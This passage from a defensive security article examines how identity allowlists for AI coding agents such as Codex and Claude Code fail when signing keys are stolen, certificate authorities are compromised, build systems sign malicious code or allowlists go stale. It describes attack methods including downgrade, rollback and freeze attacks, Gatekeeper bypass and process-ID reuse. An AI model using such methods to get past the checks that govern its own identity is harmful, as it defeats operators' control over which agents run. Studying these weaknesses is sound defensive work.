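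OpenAI replaced the certificate for Codex's command-line tool twice, first with version 0.119.0 and again after version 0.130.0. A company that approved Codex by certificate fingerprint would have had to change its allowlist twice in about two months. In a notice to administrators of Mac allowlists, OpenAI gave a new certificate fingerprint but the same Team ID, and said that rules based on the Team ID may need no changes.

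A Team ID rule is convenient for updates, but it keeps accepting software signed with a stolen key until some other check blocks that key's certificate.

### Why OpenAI delayed revocation

Revoking the old certificate would have stopped genuine software as well as fakes. OpenAI said that once it did so, macOS might block new downloads and first launches of any application signed with that certificate, including OpenAI's own earlier releases. It gave users about a month to update before the revocation.

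During that month, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarization of software signed with the old certificate. By default, macOS blocks downloaded applications that lack notarization, so a fake Codex would not open unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found signs of misuse.

This was a reasonable plan for people launching applications, but it does little for an identity issuer that checks only the signature and Team ID. Malware signed with the stolen key passes both checks whether or not Apple has notarized it. Gatekeeper might have stopped the malware at launch, but it normally checks for notarization only on files that macOS has marked as coming from the internet, and the fake Codex installer described earlier removed that mark.

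The issuer can check directly whether a program is notarized. In Apple's code requirement language, an administrator can add the condition `notarized` to the Team ID and signing identifier. This condition would exclude anything signed with the stolen key after the block began. Developers can attach Apple's proof of notarization to an application or disk image but not to a bare command-line program, so the issuer may have to contact Apple to check a tool like Codex's.

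The company could also stop accepting the old certificate without waiting for OpenAI to revoke it. After updating Codex on its laptops, it could require the new certificate's fingerprint as well as the Team ID. A developer who had missed the update could still open Codex but would lose access to the code repository until they installed the update. OpenAI planned the revocation for 38 days after the malicious job because it had to consider every user who might be unable to launch an application. A company with a few hundred laptops could probably act within days.

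Blocking notarization also did nothing about the Windows certificate in the May case, because notarization is an Apple procedure.

### Bit9's stolen key

The security company Bit9 sold software that let only approved programs run. In February 2013 it disclosed that intruders had used one of its code-signing certificates to sign malware. The intruders got in through computers on which Bit9 had failed to install its own product. Its customers' systems trusted programs signed by Bit9, so the malware could run on networks that blocked almost all other unfamiliar software. Bit9 counted 32 malicious files and three affected customers. The intruders had first used the certificate in July 2012, about six months before Bit9 noticed.

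A company could introduce the same weakness by buying identity-issuing software if that software grants identities to its own helper programs based on who signed them. A thief with the vendor's signing key could then get those identities too. The administrator should check what the product trusts by default and remove anything it doesn't need.

### Compromised certificate authorities

An attacker can also produce a valid signature in Fernhill's name without access to Fernhill's keys, by getting a certificate authority to certify a different key as Fernhill's. This happened to customers of DigiCert, a large certificate authority, in April 2026.

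Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* describes an attacker who contacted DigiCert's support staff by chat and sent malware disguised as a customer's screenshot. The malware infected two support machines. SecurityWeek dates the attack to April 2 and reports that DigiCert identified one infected machine on April 3 but didn't identify the second until April 14. Security software on the second machine wasn't working.

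The attacker then used a support feature that shows staff a customer's account as the customer sees it. The feature displayed initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. A code and an approved order were enough to collect the certificate, so the attacker collected certificates in the names of customers whose identities DigiCert had checked.

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It linked 27 to the attacker and revoked the other 33 because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. Members of the public had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them used to sign malware, including Zhong Stealer, which researchers have linked to cryptocurrency theft. DigiCert said it was lucky that a researcher's report helped it find the second infected machine.

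If Fernhill had been waiting for one of these certificates, a Windows rule that named DigiCert as the authority and Fernhill as the publisher would have allowed the attacker's malware. An entry with the fingerprint of Fernhill's existing certificate would have blocked it. A Mac rule with Fernhill's Team ID would also have blocked it, because Apple issues the certificates that carry Team IDs.

A failure at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, was potentially much wider. An intermediate authority has its own key and can issue certificates that verifiers trust because a higher authority vouches for it. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that eMudhra created eight intermediate authorities in April 2025 with private keys smaller than 256. These keys should be random numbers more than 100 digits long. Anyone could find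 one of eMudhra's by testing at most 256 values, without breaking into its systems.

Two of the eight authorities were for code signing. The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers could make malware appear to come from trusted publishers. A researcher reported the weak keys on October 17, 2026, and eMudhra revoked the certificates the next day. Nobody knows whether anyone had used the keys during the previous 17 months.

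Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* states that Apple's frameworks don't trust the two code-signing authorities, so an issuer that used those frameworks would have refused their certificates from the start. Microsoft did trust them, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. A Windows issuer that accepted every trusted authority and compared only the publisher's name could have given Tern's identity to malware signed as "Fernhill". If the issuer's rule had also named Fernhill's actual authority, the issuer would have refused the malware, which is a good reason to name both the publisher and the authority.

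Issuers that use their own list of trusted authorities have a further problem. The disclosure page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) warns that many programs don't use revocation information and need a software update. On October 19, Apple began blocking the six authorities that eMudhra had made for websites, but some command-line tools on the Mac checked neither Apple's block nor revocation. *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (hoakley, 2026) dates Apple's fixes for those tools to November 9 and 20.

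Withdrawing trust by mistake also causes problems. Help Net Security reports that in 2026, Microsoft Defender flagged DigiCert's genuine root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows systems. An issuer that relied on those roots might have refused every program certified under them.

### Build systems that sign hostile code

Attackers who control a build system don't need to steal the key, because the publisher will sign the malware for them. The best-known victim is SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. Intruders placed malware on the machine that compiled its Orion product. During a build, the malware replaced a source file with an altered copy, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine certificate and began distributing it in March 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the tampering that December. SolarWinds estimated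 that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

A publisher rule would have accepted the altered Orion, and so would a hash rule using a digest that an administrator copied from the official release. Replacing the signing key wouldn't have fixed the problem, since the next build could have been malicious too.

*DiVerify* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) cites an attack in which a North Korean group used the software company CyberLink's own signing system to sign a malicious version of a CyberLink application. The attackers needed only the ability to request a signature.

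Provenance statements might seem to solve this by recording how a publisher built a file. The TanStack packages that infected OpenAI's devices had valid ones. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance standard, identifies three weaknesses that made this possible:

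1. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from an outside contribution with the privileges of the trusted repository.
2. The release workflow shared a cache of dependencies with that workflow, so the outside code could alter what the release workflow later loaded.
3. Code running in the release workflow could read the identity token that the workflow used for signing.

The resulting statements correctly named the repository, workflow and branch, because the attackers' code did run in that workflow. An allowlist entry for TanStack's build identity would have accepted the malicious packages. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious npm releases, all with valid provenance.

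SLSA rates npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2, contrary to some reports that the TanStack packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated from one another and from the signing key. According to SLSA, a platform that met Level 3 would have prevented the change to the shared cache. Such a platform wouldn't detect malicious code from the source repository itself.

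A company could therefore accept only provenance from a builder that meets Level 3. On GitHub, publishers currently reach that level by calling a shared workflow that they don't write themselves. The company then has to trust whoever controls that workflow, though one shared workflow may be easier to protect than a separate one for every product.

SLSA also noticed that both workflow runs that published the malicious packages had failed. TanStack's tests had detected a problem, but the attackers had already used the token to publish. Standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

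### Revocation dates and timestamps

When Fernhill learns that someone has stolen its key, it asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The authority adds the certificate to a signed revocation list or reports the revocation when a verifier checks the certificate's status. On Windows, the effect on existing software depends on the revocation date the authority records and on each program's timestamp.

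Suppose a certificate is valid from time $a$ to time $b$, and an independent service confirms that Fernhill signed a program at time $t_s$. If the authority revokes the certificate with effect from $t_r$, a verifier that follows the usual rules accepts the signature when

$$a \le t_s \le b \quad \text{and} \quad t_s < t_r.$$

Suppose the thief copies the key on March 31 and uses it to sign malware on April 5, and Fernhill discovers the theft on April 20. If the authority sets $t_r$ to April 20, the malware's signature stays valid because its timestamp is earlier. If it sets $t_r$ to March 31, verifiers reject the malware but still accept Tern 4.2, which Fernhill signed in February. The thief can't choose an earlier timestamp, because the independent service supplies the time. But Fernhill may not know when the theft happened. The safest date is the day the authority issued the certificate,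 but choosing that date also invalidates everything Fernhill signed with the certificate.

DigiCert's choice was easier. Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* reports that DigiCert backdated the revocations to the day each certificate was issued. If only the attacker had used a certificate, this invalidated the malware without affecting genuine software.

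OpenAI could not separate old from new software in this way on the Mac. It warned that revoking the previous certificate would affect applications signed with it, and made no exception for those signed before the attack.

Revoking a publisher's certificate doesn't affect some allowlist entries. SPIRE's `unix:sha256` selector contains only a file's digest, so SPIRE continues to accept the file until the administrator deletes the entry. Sigstore's certificates last only minutes, so there is little left to revoke when somebody discovers a hijacked workflow. The company has to exclude the bad digests or stop trusting the workflow. SPIRE's entries can't exclude a digest, so the administrator might temporarily replace a rule that trusts the workflow with entries for known good images.

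### Checking revocation offline

A verifier can't detect a new revocation without a connection to the revocation service or a recent copy of the revocation list. Many verifiers accept a certificate when they can't reach the service, because otherwise a network fault would stop people from opening their software. Malware that can interfere with the connection can therefore keep a revoked certificate working.

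An identity issuer can be stricter. Refusing a credential on a disconnected laptop does little harm, because Tern needs a connection to reach the code repository anyway. The issuer could require revocation data less than a day old, so it could keep working through a short outage at the certificate authority. On a Mac, the issuer's developers should turn on the option that forces a revocation check, because a successful signature check doesn't necessarily include one.

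The longest time that a thief can use Tern's identity is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{discover}} + T_{\text{revoke}} + T_{\text{cache}} + T_{\text{credential}}.$$

The period of exposure after a key is stolen has four parts: the time until someone discovers the theft, the time until the authority revokes the certificate, the maximum age of revocation data the issuer accepts, and the lifetime of the last credential. With a one-day cache and ten-minute credentials, the last two parts add little more than a day. In the Bit9 case, discovery alone took about six months. In the first OpenAI case, the planned revocation came four weeks after the announcement. Shortening the credential lifetime from ten minutes to five would make no practical difference in either case.

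### How often do attackers abuse code signing?

The best-known measurements are several years old. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) examined signed Windows malware, excluding adware and other merely unwanted programs, and tried to establish how the malware's developers had obtained their signatures. A certificate that had signed both malware and legitimate software suggested that someone had stolen the publisher's key. A certificate found only on malware was more likely to have come from a certificate authority that had been deceived about the applicant.

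One study found 325 signed malware samples. Of these, 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of those certificates by the time of the study. The other 136 samples had signatures that didn't match the file, often because someone had copied them from legitimate software. A proper check rejects such files, but at least 34 antivirus products did not check properly. An issuer that reads the publisher's name from a file without verifying the signature would make the same mistake.

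Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) followed this with *The Broken Shield*, which combined seven datasets to study revocation. On average, certificate authorities revoked a certificate about 171 days after malware signed with it first appeared. The researchers also found malware whose signatures stayed valid after revocation because the authority had set the revocation date too late, as in the April 20 example.

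To estimate how many stolen certificates nobody had found, they used a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one source finds $n_1$ certificates, an independent source finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the simplest estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if one source found 100 certificates and another found 80, with 20 in common, the estimated total would be 400, although together they found only 160. The study concluded that even a large antivirus company saw only a minority of the abused certificates.

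These figures cover Windows malware in general and come from samples that security companies had already detected. They don't give the probability that someone will steal a particular AI company's key. Certificate rules have also changed since then.

More recent evidence consists mainly of individual cases. *Code-signing certificate abuse in the Black Basta chat leaks* (Walton, 2025) draws on leaked messages to show how a ransomware gang used signing certificates in its malware campaigns. In its 2026 case, DigiCert revoked the certificates within 24 hours of discovering the problem. This was much faster than the 2018 average, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the study behind that average measured from when the malware appeared.

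### Which remedies help?

The remedies address different failures, and a publisher that protects its key well may still sign malicious code.

| Remedy | Someone steals the publisher's key | An authority certifies an impostor | The build system produces malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key held in hardware | Prevents copying, but not misuse in place | No help | No help |
| Second required signer | Thief needs both keys | Helps if a different authority certifies the second signer | Helps only if the second signer checks the build independently |
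| Transparency log | Publisher may notice | Publisher may notice | Entry looks normal |
| Short-lived certificate | Less time to sign malware | Less time to sign malware | No help |
| Independent rebuild | Reveals a file that doesn't match the source | Reveals a file that doesn't match the source | Reveals tampering during the build, but not in the source |

A hardware security module signs data without releasing the private key. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required publishers to keep the keys for publicly trusted code-signing certificates in such hardware. These rules do not cover Apple's Developer ID certificates. If OpenAI's Mac key had existed only in hardware, malware that copied a source code repository could not have taken it.

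A hardware security module would have offered less protection in the Axios case, because malicious code inside the signing job might have been able to request a signature. But the code could have done so only while it had access, and OpenAI could have compared the signatures in the module's log with its releases. The credentials for using the module need as much protection as the key did before.

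Fernhill could require one signature from its build system and another from a release manager, and the issuer could refuse Tern unless both were present. This would stop a thief with only one key. It wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack if the release manager had simply signed the file that the build system supplied.

The second signer needs evidence from somewhere else, such as a matching digest from a separate machine that has built Tern from the same source code. SLSA recommends independent rebuilding and notes that the altered TanStack cache wouldn't have affected a rebuilder with its own infrastructure. However, if an attacker changes the source code, both machines will build the malware.

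Fernhill can watch a transparency log for signatures it didn't make, but the log doesn't stop the first one from working. The log helps only if the issuer refuses software that isn't in it. Ordinary Windows and Mac signatures don't have to be publicly logged, so someone who steals one of those keys can use it without leaving this evidence. Google searched public certificate logs and found no certificates issued from eMudhra's website authorities, but no equivalent record covers the two code-signing authorities.

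In the TanStack case, the log entries came from the expected workflow. To notice anything wrong, Fernhill would have to compare such entries with its release schedule or use the failed-run alert that SLSA suggests.

**Short-lived certificates.** DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* describes an industry change in early 2026 that cut the maximum life of a certificate from 39 months to 459 days. This gives a thief about 60% less time to sign new malware, but signatures timestamped before the certificate expires can remain valid afterwards. Sigstore's method reduces the signing period to minutes, but TanStack's attackers obtained a new certificate through the hijacked workflow.

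### Spreading trust across identity providers

If an attacker takes over the login provider that Sigstore relies on, or the signer's account there, Sigstore will certify the attacker's key. Okafor and colleagues designed DiVerify to remove this single point of failure and to limit the damage from a compromised signing tool.

With DiVerify, the signing tool first works out which permissions the signer needs for a release, such as the right to write to Tern's image repository. The signer logs in with several providers, and each provider checks the permissions it knows about and includes them in a signed token. The certificate authority then confirms that enough providers identify the same person, usually by email address, and compares the permissions they report. If providers disagree about a permission, a majority decides. If some give no answer, the design requires two-thirds. The resulting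 certificate lists what the signer may sign, and the verifier refuses any other software.

An attacker who controlled only one provider could no longer impersonate Fernhill's release manager. An attacker who compromised a signing tool with a certificate for the photo editor couldn't use that certificate to sign Tern, but could still sign a malicious photo editor, because that is within the certificate's scope.

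Okafor and colleagues built a prototype by modifying Sigstore. They argue, based on an analysis of the design, that it resists compromised providers, assuming an attacker won't control enough of them to reach the threshold. The prototype used GitHub both to log signers in and to report their permissions. Other providers couldn't read those permissions directly, so the prototype didn't yet have several independent sources for them.

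DiVerify would probably not have stopped the TanStack attack. The hijacked workflow had permission to publish the packages, so a certificate limited to those packages would have covered the malicious releases. The design also assumes a signer who logs in with several providers, but an automated build on GitHub normally gets its identity from GitHub alone.

### Waiting before accepting a release

A company that can't inspect Fernhill's build system can still delay accepting new releases. OpenAI reported that the updated settings, which include a minimum package age, would have prevented the two employees' devices from downloading the malicious TanStack package. A company could apply the same idea to its allowlist by waiting several days before adding a new version of Tern, so that other people have time to find and report problems.

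The delay helps only if someone discovers the attack before the waiting period ends. Nobody publicly reported the altered SolarWinds software for about nine months, and few companies could wait that long for updates. Waiting also leaves known flaws in place. If Fernhill releases an urgent fix, the administrator has to decide whether to accept it early. The waiting period has to start when the company first sees the release, because an attacker who controls the build could put an old date in the file.

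## What happens when the allowlist is out of date?

An out-of-date allowlist can cause errors even when nobody has stolen a key. The issuer will refuse a new release of Tern that the company wants if it isn't on the list yet, and will keep accepting an old release with a known flaw if it hasn't been removed. An administrator can fix either problem by editing the list, but a laptop that never receives the edit will keep using last month's copy.

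### New releases that nobody has approved

Suppose the list names exact digests, Fernhill publishes a new Tern every $T$ days, and every laptop installs it at once. The company needs $L$ days to approve each release. Until the approval arrives, the issuer refuses the version on the laptops, so the share of time that Tern spends without an identity is

$$r = \begin{cases} L/T & \text{if } L < T \\ 1 & \text{if } L \ge T. \end{cases}$$

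If a new version of Tern comes out every two days and approval takes one day, the issuer refuses Tern half the time. If approval takes two days or more, the laptops have already replaced each version by the time the administrator adds its digest to the list.

Real agents change about this fast. Anthropic's release record for Claude Code has 26 entries for October 2026, on 21 different dates, which averages one every 1.2 days over the month. Each entry seems to cover one version, since Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), an earlier copy of the record, lists version 2.1.113 for April 17 and 2.1.114 for April 18. The version numbers point to a similar rate. *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), from Releasebot, a site that collects release notes, first recorded 2.1.326 on November 17. The last part of the number had risen by 212 in the 213 days since April 18, though Anthropic may have skipped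 some numbers.

Codex's command-line tool changes less often. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine releases from October 27 to November 18, or one every 2.75 days. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates version 0.136.0 to June 1, and the tool had reached 0.170.0 by November 18. That is a new minor version every five days on average, with smaller bug-fix releases in between.

These releases don't come at even intervals, so the averages overstate the problem somewhat. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the actual gaps between releases, the refused share is

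$$r = \frac{\sum_i \min(g_i, L)}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

The table applies this to the two release records, counting several releases on one day as a single release.

| Time to approve a release | Claude Code refused, October 1 to 31 | Codex refused, October 27 to November 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 11% | 5% |
| 1 day | 67% | 27% |
| 3 days | 93% | 64% |

If approval takes three days, the simple formula implies that both agents are always refused. In practice the list sometimes catches up, for example between October 9 and 14, when Anthropic released nothing.

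The figures assume that laptops update immediately. That is fair for Claude Code, which automatically updates itself often. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207* records a fix for a bug that overwrote users' own launcher scripts "on every release". The assumption may be less accurate for Codex, because OpenAI's record gives an npm command for installing a particular version, and people who update by hand tend to wait.

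### Approving before installing

The refusals happen because the laptop gets the release before the release's digest is on the list. The company can prevent this by turning off automatic updates and having its software-management tool install each release only after the digest is listed. The refused share then falls to zero, however long approval takes, provided the old digest stays on the list until all the laptops have the new release.

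The drawback is that everyone runs older software. If several people can review releases in parallel, each release arrives $L$ days late. A single reviewer who needs three days per release can't keep up with Claude Code, and the queue would grow forever. That reviewer should skip to the newest release each time. The laptops would then get a new version every three days, and each version would be at least three days old when it was installed and about six days old when it was replaced.

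Anthropic offers a "stable" update channel for Claude Code that typically runs about a week behind the newest release. A company could use that week to approve each version before its laptops receive it.

A delay of a few days matters most when the release fixes a security flaw. The notes for Codex 0.170.0, as Releasebot reproduces them, include a fix for child threads that lost their sandbox restrictions (the limits on which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach). Anyone can read those notes on the day of release, so a company with a three-day review would run the flawed version for three days after the flaw became public. Such a company needs a faster procedure for urgent fixes, agreed on beforehand.

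### Old releases that stay on the list

A company that approves every Claude Code release quickly has a different problem if it never deletes old digests. At October's rate, it would collect about 312 digests a year for each platform, and every file matching one of them could still obtain the coding agent's identity.

Some old versions left on an allowlist would be useful to an attacker. On October 8, Anthropic fixed a fault in hooks, which are checks a company can add to Claude Code to block certain actions. Hooks written as instructions, such as "Block commands that…", had been allowing actions they should have blocked. If the company relies on such a hook and still lists a version from before the fix, an attacker who can place files on the laptop can bring back the fault by reinstalling the genuine older version, without altering the agent. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack,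 and a digest check can't detect it because the old file is exactly the one the company approved.

The simplest remedy is an automatic deletion rule, such as one that keeps the current release and its predecessor and removes everything else a week after each approval. A publisher rule with a minimum version achieves the same thing with one edit. A laptop that has been switched off for a month will then start with a version the issuer rejects, but this does little harm because the management tool can update Tern without Tern's credential.

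### How long a removed program keeps its access

Deleting an entry doesn't take effect everywhere at once. If the new list takes up to $d$ to reach every machine, and a credential lasts for $c$, the worst delay before a removed program loses its credential is

$$D = d + c.$$

Suppose distribution takes five minutes and credentials last an hour. The administrator deletes Tern 4.2 from the allowlist at 12:00. Just before 12:05, a laptop that still has the old list gives Tern 4.2 a new credential, which works until almost 13:05. The worst delay is therefore 65 minutes. Instant distribution would shorten it by only five minutes, while cutting the credential lifetime to ten minutes would reduce it to 15.

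In SPIRE, distribution normally accounts for only a small part of the delay. According to SPIFFE's configuration reference, the host daemon synchronizes with the server every five seconds by default. After each failed attempt, it multiplies the interval by 1.5, up to a maximum of about four minutes. So after an outage, a daemon may take up to about four minutes to receive a deletion once the server is back. Administrators can set a lower maximum.

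Credentials can last much longer than an hour so that programs keep working through an outage. SPIRE's `availability_target` setting specifies how much server or daemon downtime programs should be able to survive. The minimum is 24 hours, and SPIRE guarantees the target only if certificates last at least 12 hours longer, which means at least 36 hours in total. A program that received a new certificate just before being removed from the allowlist could therefore keep using it for a day and a half. The setting applies only to X.509 certificates, so a company could give a dangerous agent short-lived tokens instead and accept that an outage will stop it sooner.

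Open sessions can add to the delay because many services check a credential only when a connection opens. If the repository lets a connection stay open for up to eight hours, Tern 4.2 could connect just before 13:05 and still be working at 21:00. With a maximum session length of $s$, the worst delay becomes $d + c + s$, and without a maximum there is no limit. The repository can avoid this by closing each connection when the credential that opened it expires.

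In an emergency, the administrator might want the repository to reject Tern 4.2 directly. Usually it can't, because Tern 4.2 and Tern 4.3 both hold credentials with the name "coding agent", and blocking that name would cut off both versions. That may still be the right decision for an hour if someone is exploiting the flaw.

### Machines that never see the new list

The calculation above assumes that the list arrives. An attacker who has a use for Tern 4.2 may try to make sure it doesn't.

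Suppose the company publishes the allowlist as a signed file that each laptop's issuer downloads from a web server. Version 42 of the list contains Tern 4.2, and version 43 removes it. An attacker who controls the web server can't forge a list without the company's key, but version 42's signature is still valid. If a laptop already has version 43, the attacker can offer it version 42 again. This is a rollback attack, which downgrades the list instead of the program. If the laptop still has version 42, the attacker can keep reporting that 42 is the newest. This is a freeze attack, and to the laptop it looks the same as if nobody had changed the list.

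The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing software updates safely. Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine described its design in 2010, aiming for an update system that could survive the theft of some of its keys. TUF was made for software packages, but its defences also work for an allowlist, because that too is a file that many machines must fetch and trust.

The defence against rollback is a version counter inside the signed file. The issuer remembers the highest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower. The defence against freezing is an expiry date, also inside the signed file. The company signs a fresh statement at regular intervals even when the entries haven't changed, so a laptop that stops receiving fresh statements can tell that something is wrong. If $k$ is the number of signatures required, $v_0$ the highest version accepted so far and $t_{\text{exp}}$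 the expiry date, the issuer accepts a list of version $v$ at time $t$ when

$$\text{valid signatures} \ge k, \qquad v \ge v_0, \qquad t < t_{\text{exp}}.$$

Frequent signing requires keeping a key on a machine that is always online, where it is easiest to steal. TUF deals with this by dividing the signing among four roles with separate keys.

| TUF role | What its keys would sign for an allowlist | Typical handling |
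|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys belong to each role, and how many must sign | Offline, used rarely |
| Targets | The allowlist, identified by its digest | Held by administrators, used at each change |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets file | Used at each change |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current | Online, used every hour or so |

The issuer on the laptop fetches the timestamp statement first and checks its signature and expiry. That statement identifies the snapshot, the snapshot gives the version of the targets file, and the targets file gives the digest of the allowlist. A thief who steals only the timestamp key can make the current allowlist pass as up to date for longer than the company intended (a freeze), but only until the other files expire. The thief can't add malware to the list, because that requires the targets keys.

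Threshold signatures protect against the theft or loss of a key that signs the allowlist. If the root file requires two of three administrators to sign each allowlist, a thief can't change it with one stolen key, and the company can still sign new versions if it loses one. The company can then use the root keys to replace the stolen or lost key without visiting every laptop.

The counter and the expiry date each have a weak point. A new laptop has no stored version number, so it would accept any old list that hasn't expired. This is one reason to keep expiry periods short. The expiry check depends on the laptop's clock, and malware with administrator rights could set the clock back, though such malware could probably attack the issuer directly.

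SPIRE's usual setup avoids part of this problem. The daemon gets its entries over an encrypted connection from a server whose identity it verifies, so someone on the network can't feed it an old list. They can still block the connection, which leaves the daemon with its old entries. But the daemon also can't get new certificates signed, so the freeze ends when the certificates it already holds expire. That takes up to an hour with one-hour certificates, and up to 36 hours with the longer-lived certificates needed for a 24-hour availability target.

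### The Windows driver blocklist

Lists also become outdated with no attacker involved. Drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, run with the kernel's privileges. Attackers have often installed a genuine, properly signed driver with a known flaw and then used the flaw to take over the kernel. Microsoft keeps a blocklist of such drivers. Like an allowlist with a leftover entry, an outdated copy of that blocklist lets through an old program that is known to be dangerous.

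In October 2022, the security researcher Will Dormann showed that many Windows 10 machines were still using a 2019 copy of the list. Microsoft had kept adding drivers to the list during those three years, and customers had reason to think that Windows Update was delivering the additions. Microsoft acknowledged a gap in synchronization between versions of Windows and corrected it.

The blocklist has improved, and it has been on by default since the 2022 release of Windows 11. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company updates the built-in copy with each major Windows release, typically once or twice a year, and occasionally through ordinary servicing. Microsoft also publishes a fuller list that administrators can apply through App Control. It leaves some of those entries out of the built-in copy because blocking a driver can break the hardware that depends on it. A default Windows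 machine can therefore still accept a driver that Microsoft has publicly identified as vulnerable.

The 2022 failure lasted so long because the published list looked up to date, and few people compared it with the copies on the machines. An administrator of an identity allowlist can automate that comparison. Each issuer can report which version of the list it is using and when it last received a copy, and the company can raise an alarm for any issuer more than, say, an hour behind.

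### When the list expires

An allowlist's expiry date is useful only if something happens when it passes. The issuer can refuse to issue any credentials until a fresh list arrives, or it can keep using the old one.

| When the list has expired, the issuer | If a fault stopped the updates | If an attacker stopped the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Every agent loses its identity until someone repairs the fault | A removed program loses access when its last credential expires |
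| Allows | Agents keep working | A removed program can renew its access indefinitely |

Suppose the company signs a new timestamp every hour, and each one lasts 24 hours. The signing job fails just after its 18:00 run on a Friday, and nobody notices until Monday, when an administrator repairs it at 09:00. The last timestamp expired at 18:00 on Saturday. If the issuers refuse requests after expiry, they issue no credentials for 39 hours. If they keep issuing credentials, the failure disrupts nobody, but an attacker who blocks the updates can keep Tern 4.2 working for as long as the block lasts.

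A longer statement lifetime allows more time for repairs but also lets an attacker freeze the list for longer. If each statement lasts for $E$ and the company signs one every $R$, staff have at least $E - R$ to repair a failed signing job before agents stop. An attacker who freezes the list can keep a removed program's credentials working for up to $E + c$. With $E$ at 24 hours, the company has at least 23 hours for repairs, and a freeze can last 25 hours with one-hour credentials. With $E$ at 72 hours, the Friday failure does no harm because the statement lasts until Monday evening, but a freeze can then last 73 hours. An alarm after two missed signatures is better than a longer lifetime, provided someone responds to it on a Saturday.

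For agents that can do serious damage, refusing is usually the right choice. It is safer for an agent that deploys software to production to wait until Monday than to run a withdrawn version. For a coding agent whose changes a person reviews before merging, the company might allow a day or two of grace and have the issuers send warnings during that time. The grace period must end, because otherwise the expiry date has no effect. Refusing also lets an attacker stop every agent by keeping the list server offline for long enough. Several independent copies of the list make this harder, and because the list is signed, the company doesn't have to trust the machines that host them.

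Anthropic's Claude Code handles failed checks and missing policies differently in different parts of the program. If a hook fails to start or times out, the action goes ahead by default. Since October 8, administrators can block the action instead by setting `onFailure: "block"` on hooks that run a command or call a web address. Since October 31, Claude Code also refuses a stored copy of an organization's centrally managed settings if it fails verification. When a Team or Enterprise session can't load the organization's policy at startup, Claude Code withholds WebFetch, the tool that reads web pages, until the policy arrives, but the developer can still use the rest of the program. An identity issuer could similarly issue a credential with fewer permissions when its list has expired, if the repository can tell it apart from a full credential.

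### Why outages lead to broad rules

Wrong refusals get more attention than wrong acceptances. Developers complain within minutes when the issuer refuses Tern 4.3, but everything appears to work when it accepts Tern 4.0, or malware carrying a stolen signature. An administrator who responds only to complaints will therefore keep loosening the list.

Going by the release figures, a company that approves releases in a day and lets Claude Code update itself would have had a refused version on its laptops for two thirds of October. After a few weeks of that, somebody with authority will ask for a permanent fix. A change of certificate, such as OpenAI made twice in 2026, puts the same pressure on anyone whose entries name a fingerprint. The administrator could replace the digests with a Team ID alone on a Mac or a path and user ID on Linux, or let a script approve every release that has a valid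 signature. Each of these fixes stops the refusals immediately, and developers then have no reason to ask for the strict rule back.

A publisher rule with a minimum version can still suit an agent that changes this fast, but it is much better to choose that rule deliberately than to settle for a bare Team ID in a rush late at night. Anthropic's settings for the AI models that Claude Code may call make the choice explicit. With `availableModelsMatch` set to `"exact"`, an entry allows only the version it names, and new releases stay blocked until an administrator lists them.

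If an outage forces an exception, it should have an end date. SPIRE entries can carry an expiry time, after which the server deletes them, so an administrator can admit a broader set of programs for 48 hours without having to remember to undo the change. Frequent exceptions are a sign that the approval process is too slow for the agent, and that the company should either delay installing releases or review them faster.

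## Can the check itself be deceived, and what does hardware add?

Even a strict, current allowlist gives the wrong result if the issuer inspects one thing and the computer runs another. For example, the issuer might read the file of the wrong process, or verify a part of a file that the operating system never loads. Most of these gaps have known fixes. An attacker who controls the laptop's kernel is harder to stop, because nearly all of the issuer's evidence comes from the kernel, and the attacker can supply whatever evidence the allowlist requires.

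### Reused process IDs

If the caller exits before the host daemon inspects it and the kernel reassigns its process ID, the daemon inspects a program that never made the request.

Software with this flaw is still in use. Native Access, an installer for music software, has a helper on Macs that runs with administrator rights and is supposed to accept requests only from correctly signed callers. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24071* reports that the helper used the caller's process ID to look up its signature, which left it open to attacks that reuse process IDs.

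On Linux, the fix is a process file descriptor (pidfd), a handle that keeps referring to the same process even if its ID is reused. Since version 6.5, the kernel can supply a pidfd for the process at the other end of a socket. After inspecting the caller, the daemon uses the pidfd to check whether the caller is still running. If it is, no other process can have held the caller's ID during the inspection.

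On a Mac, the version number in the audit token serves the same purpose. The issuer has to use the whole token for every lookup, because the flaw returns if any step uses the process ID alone.

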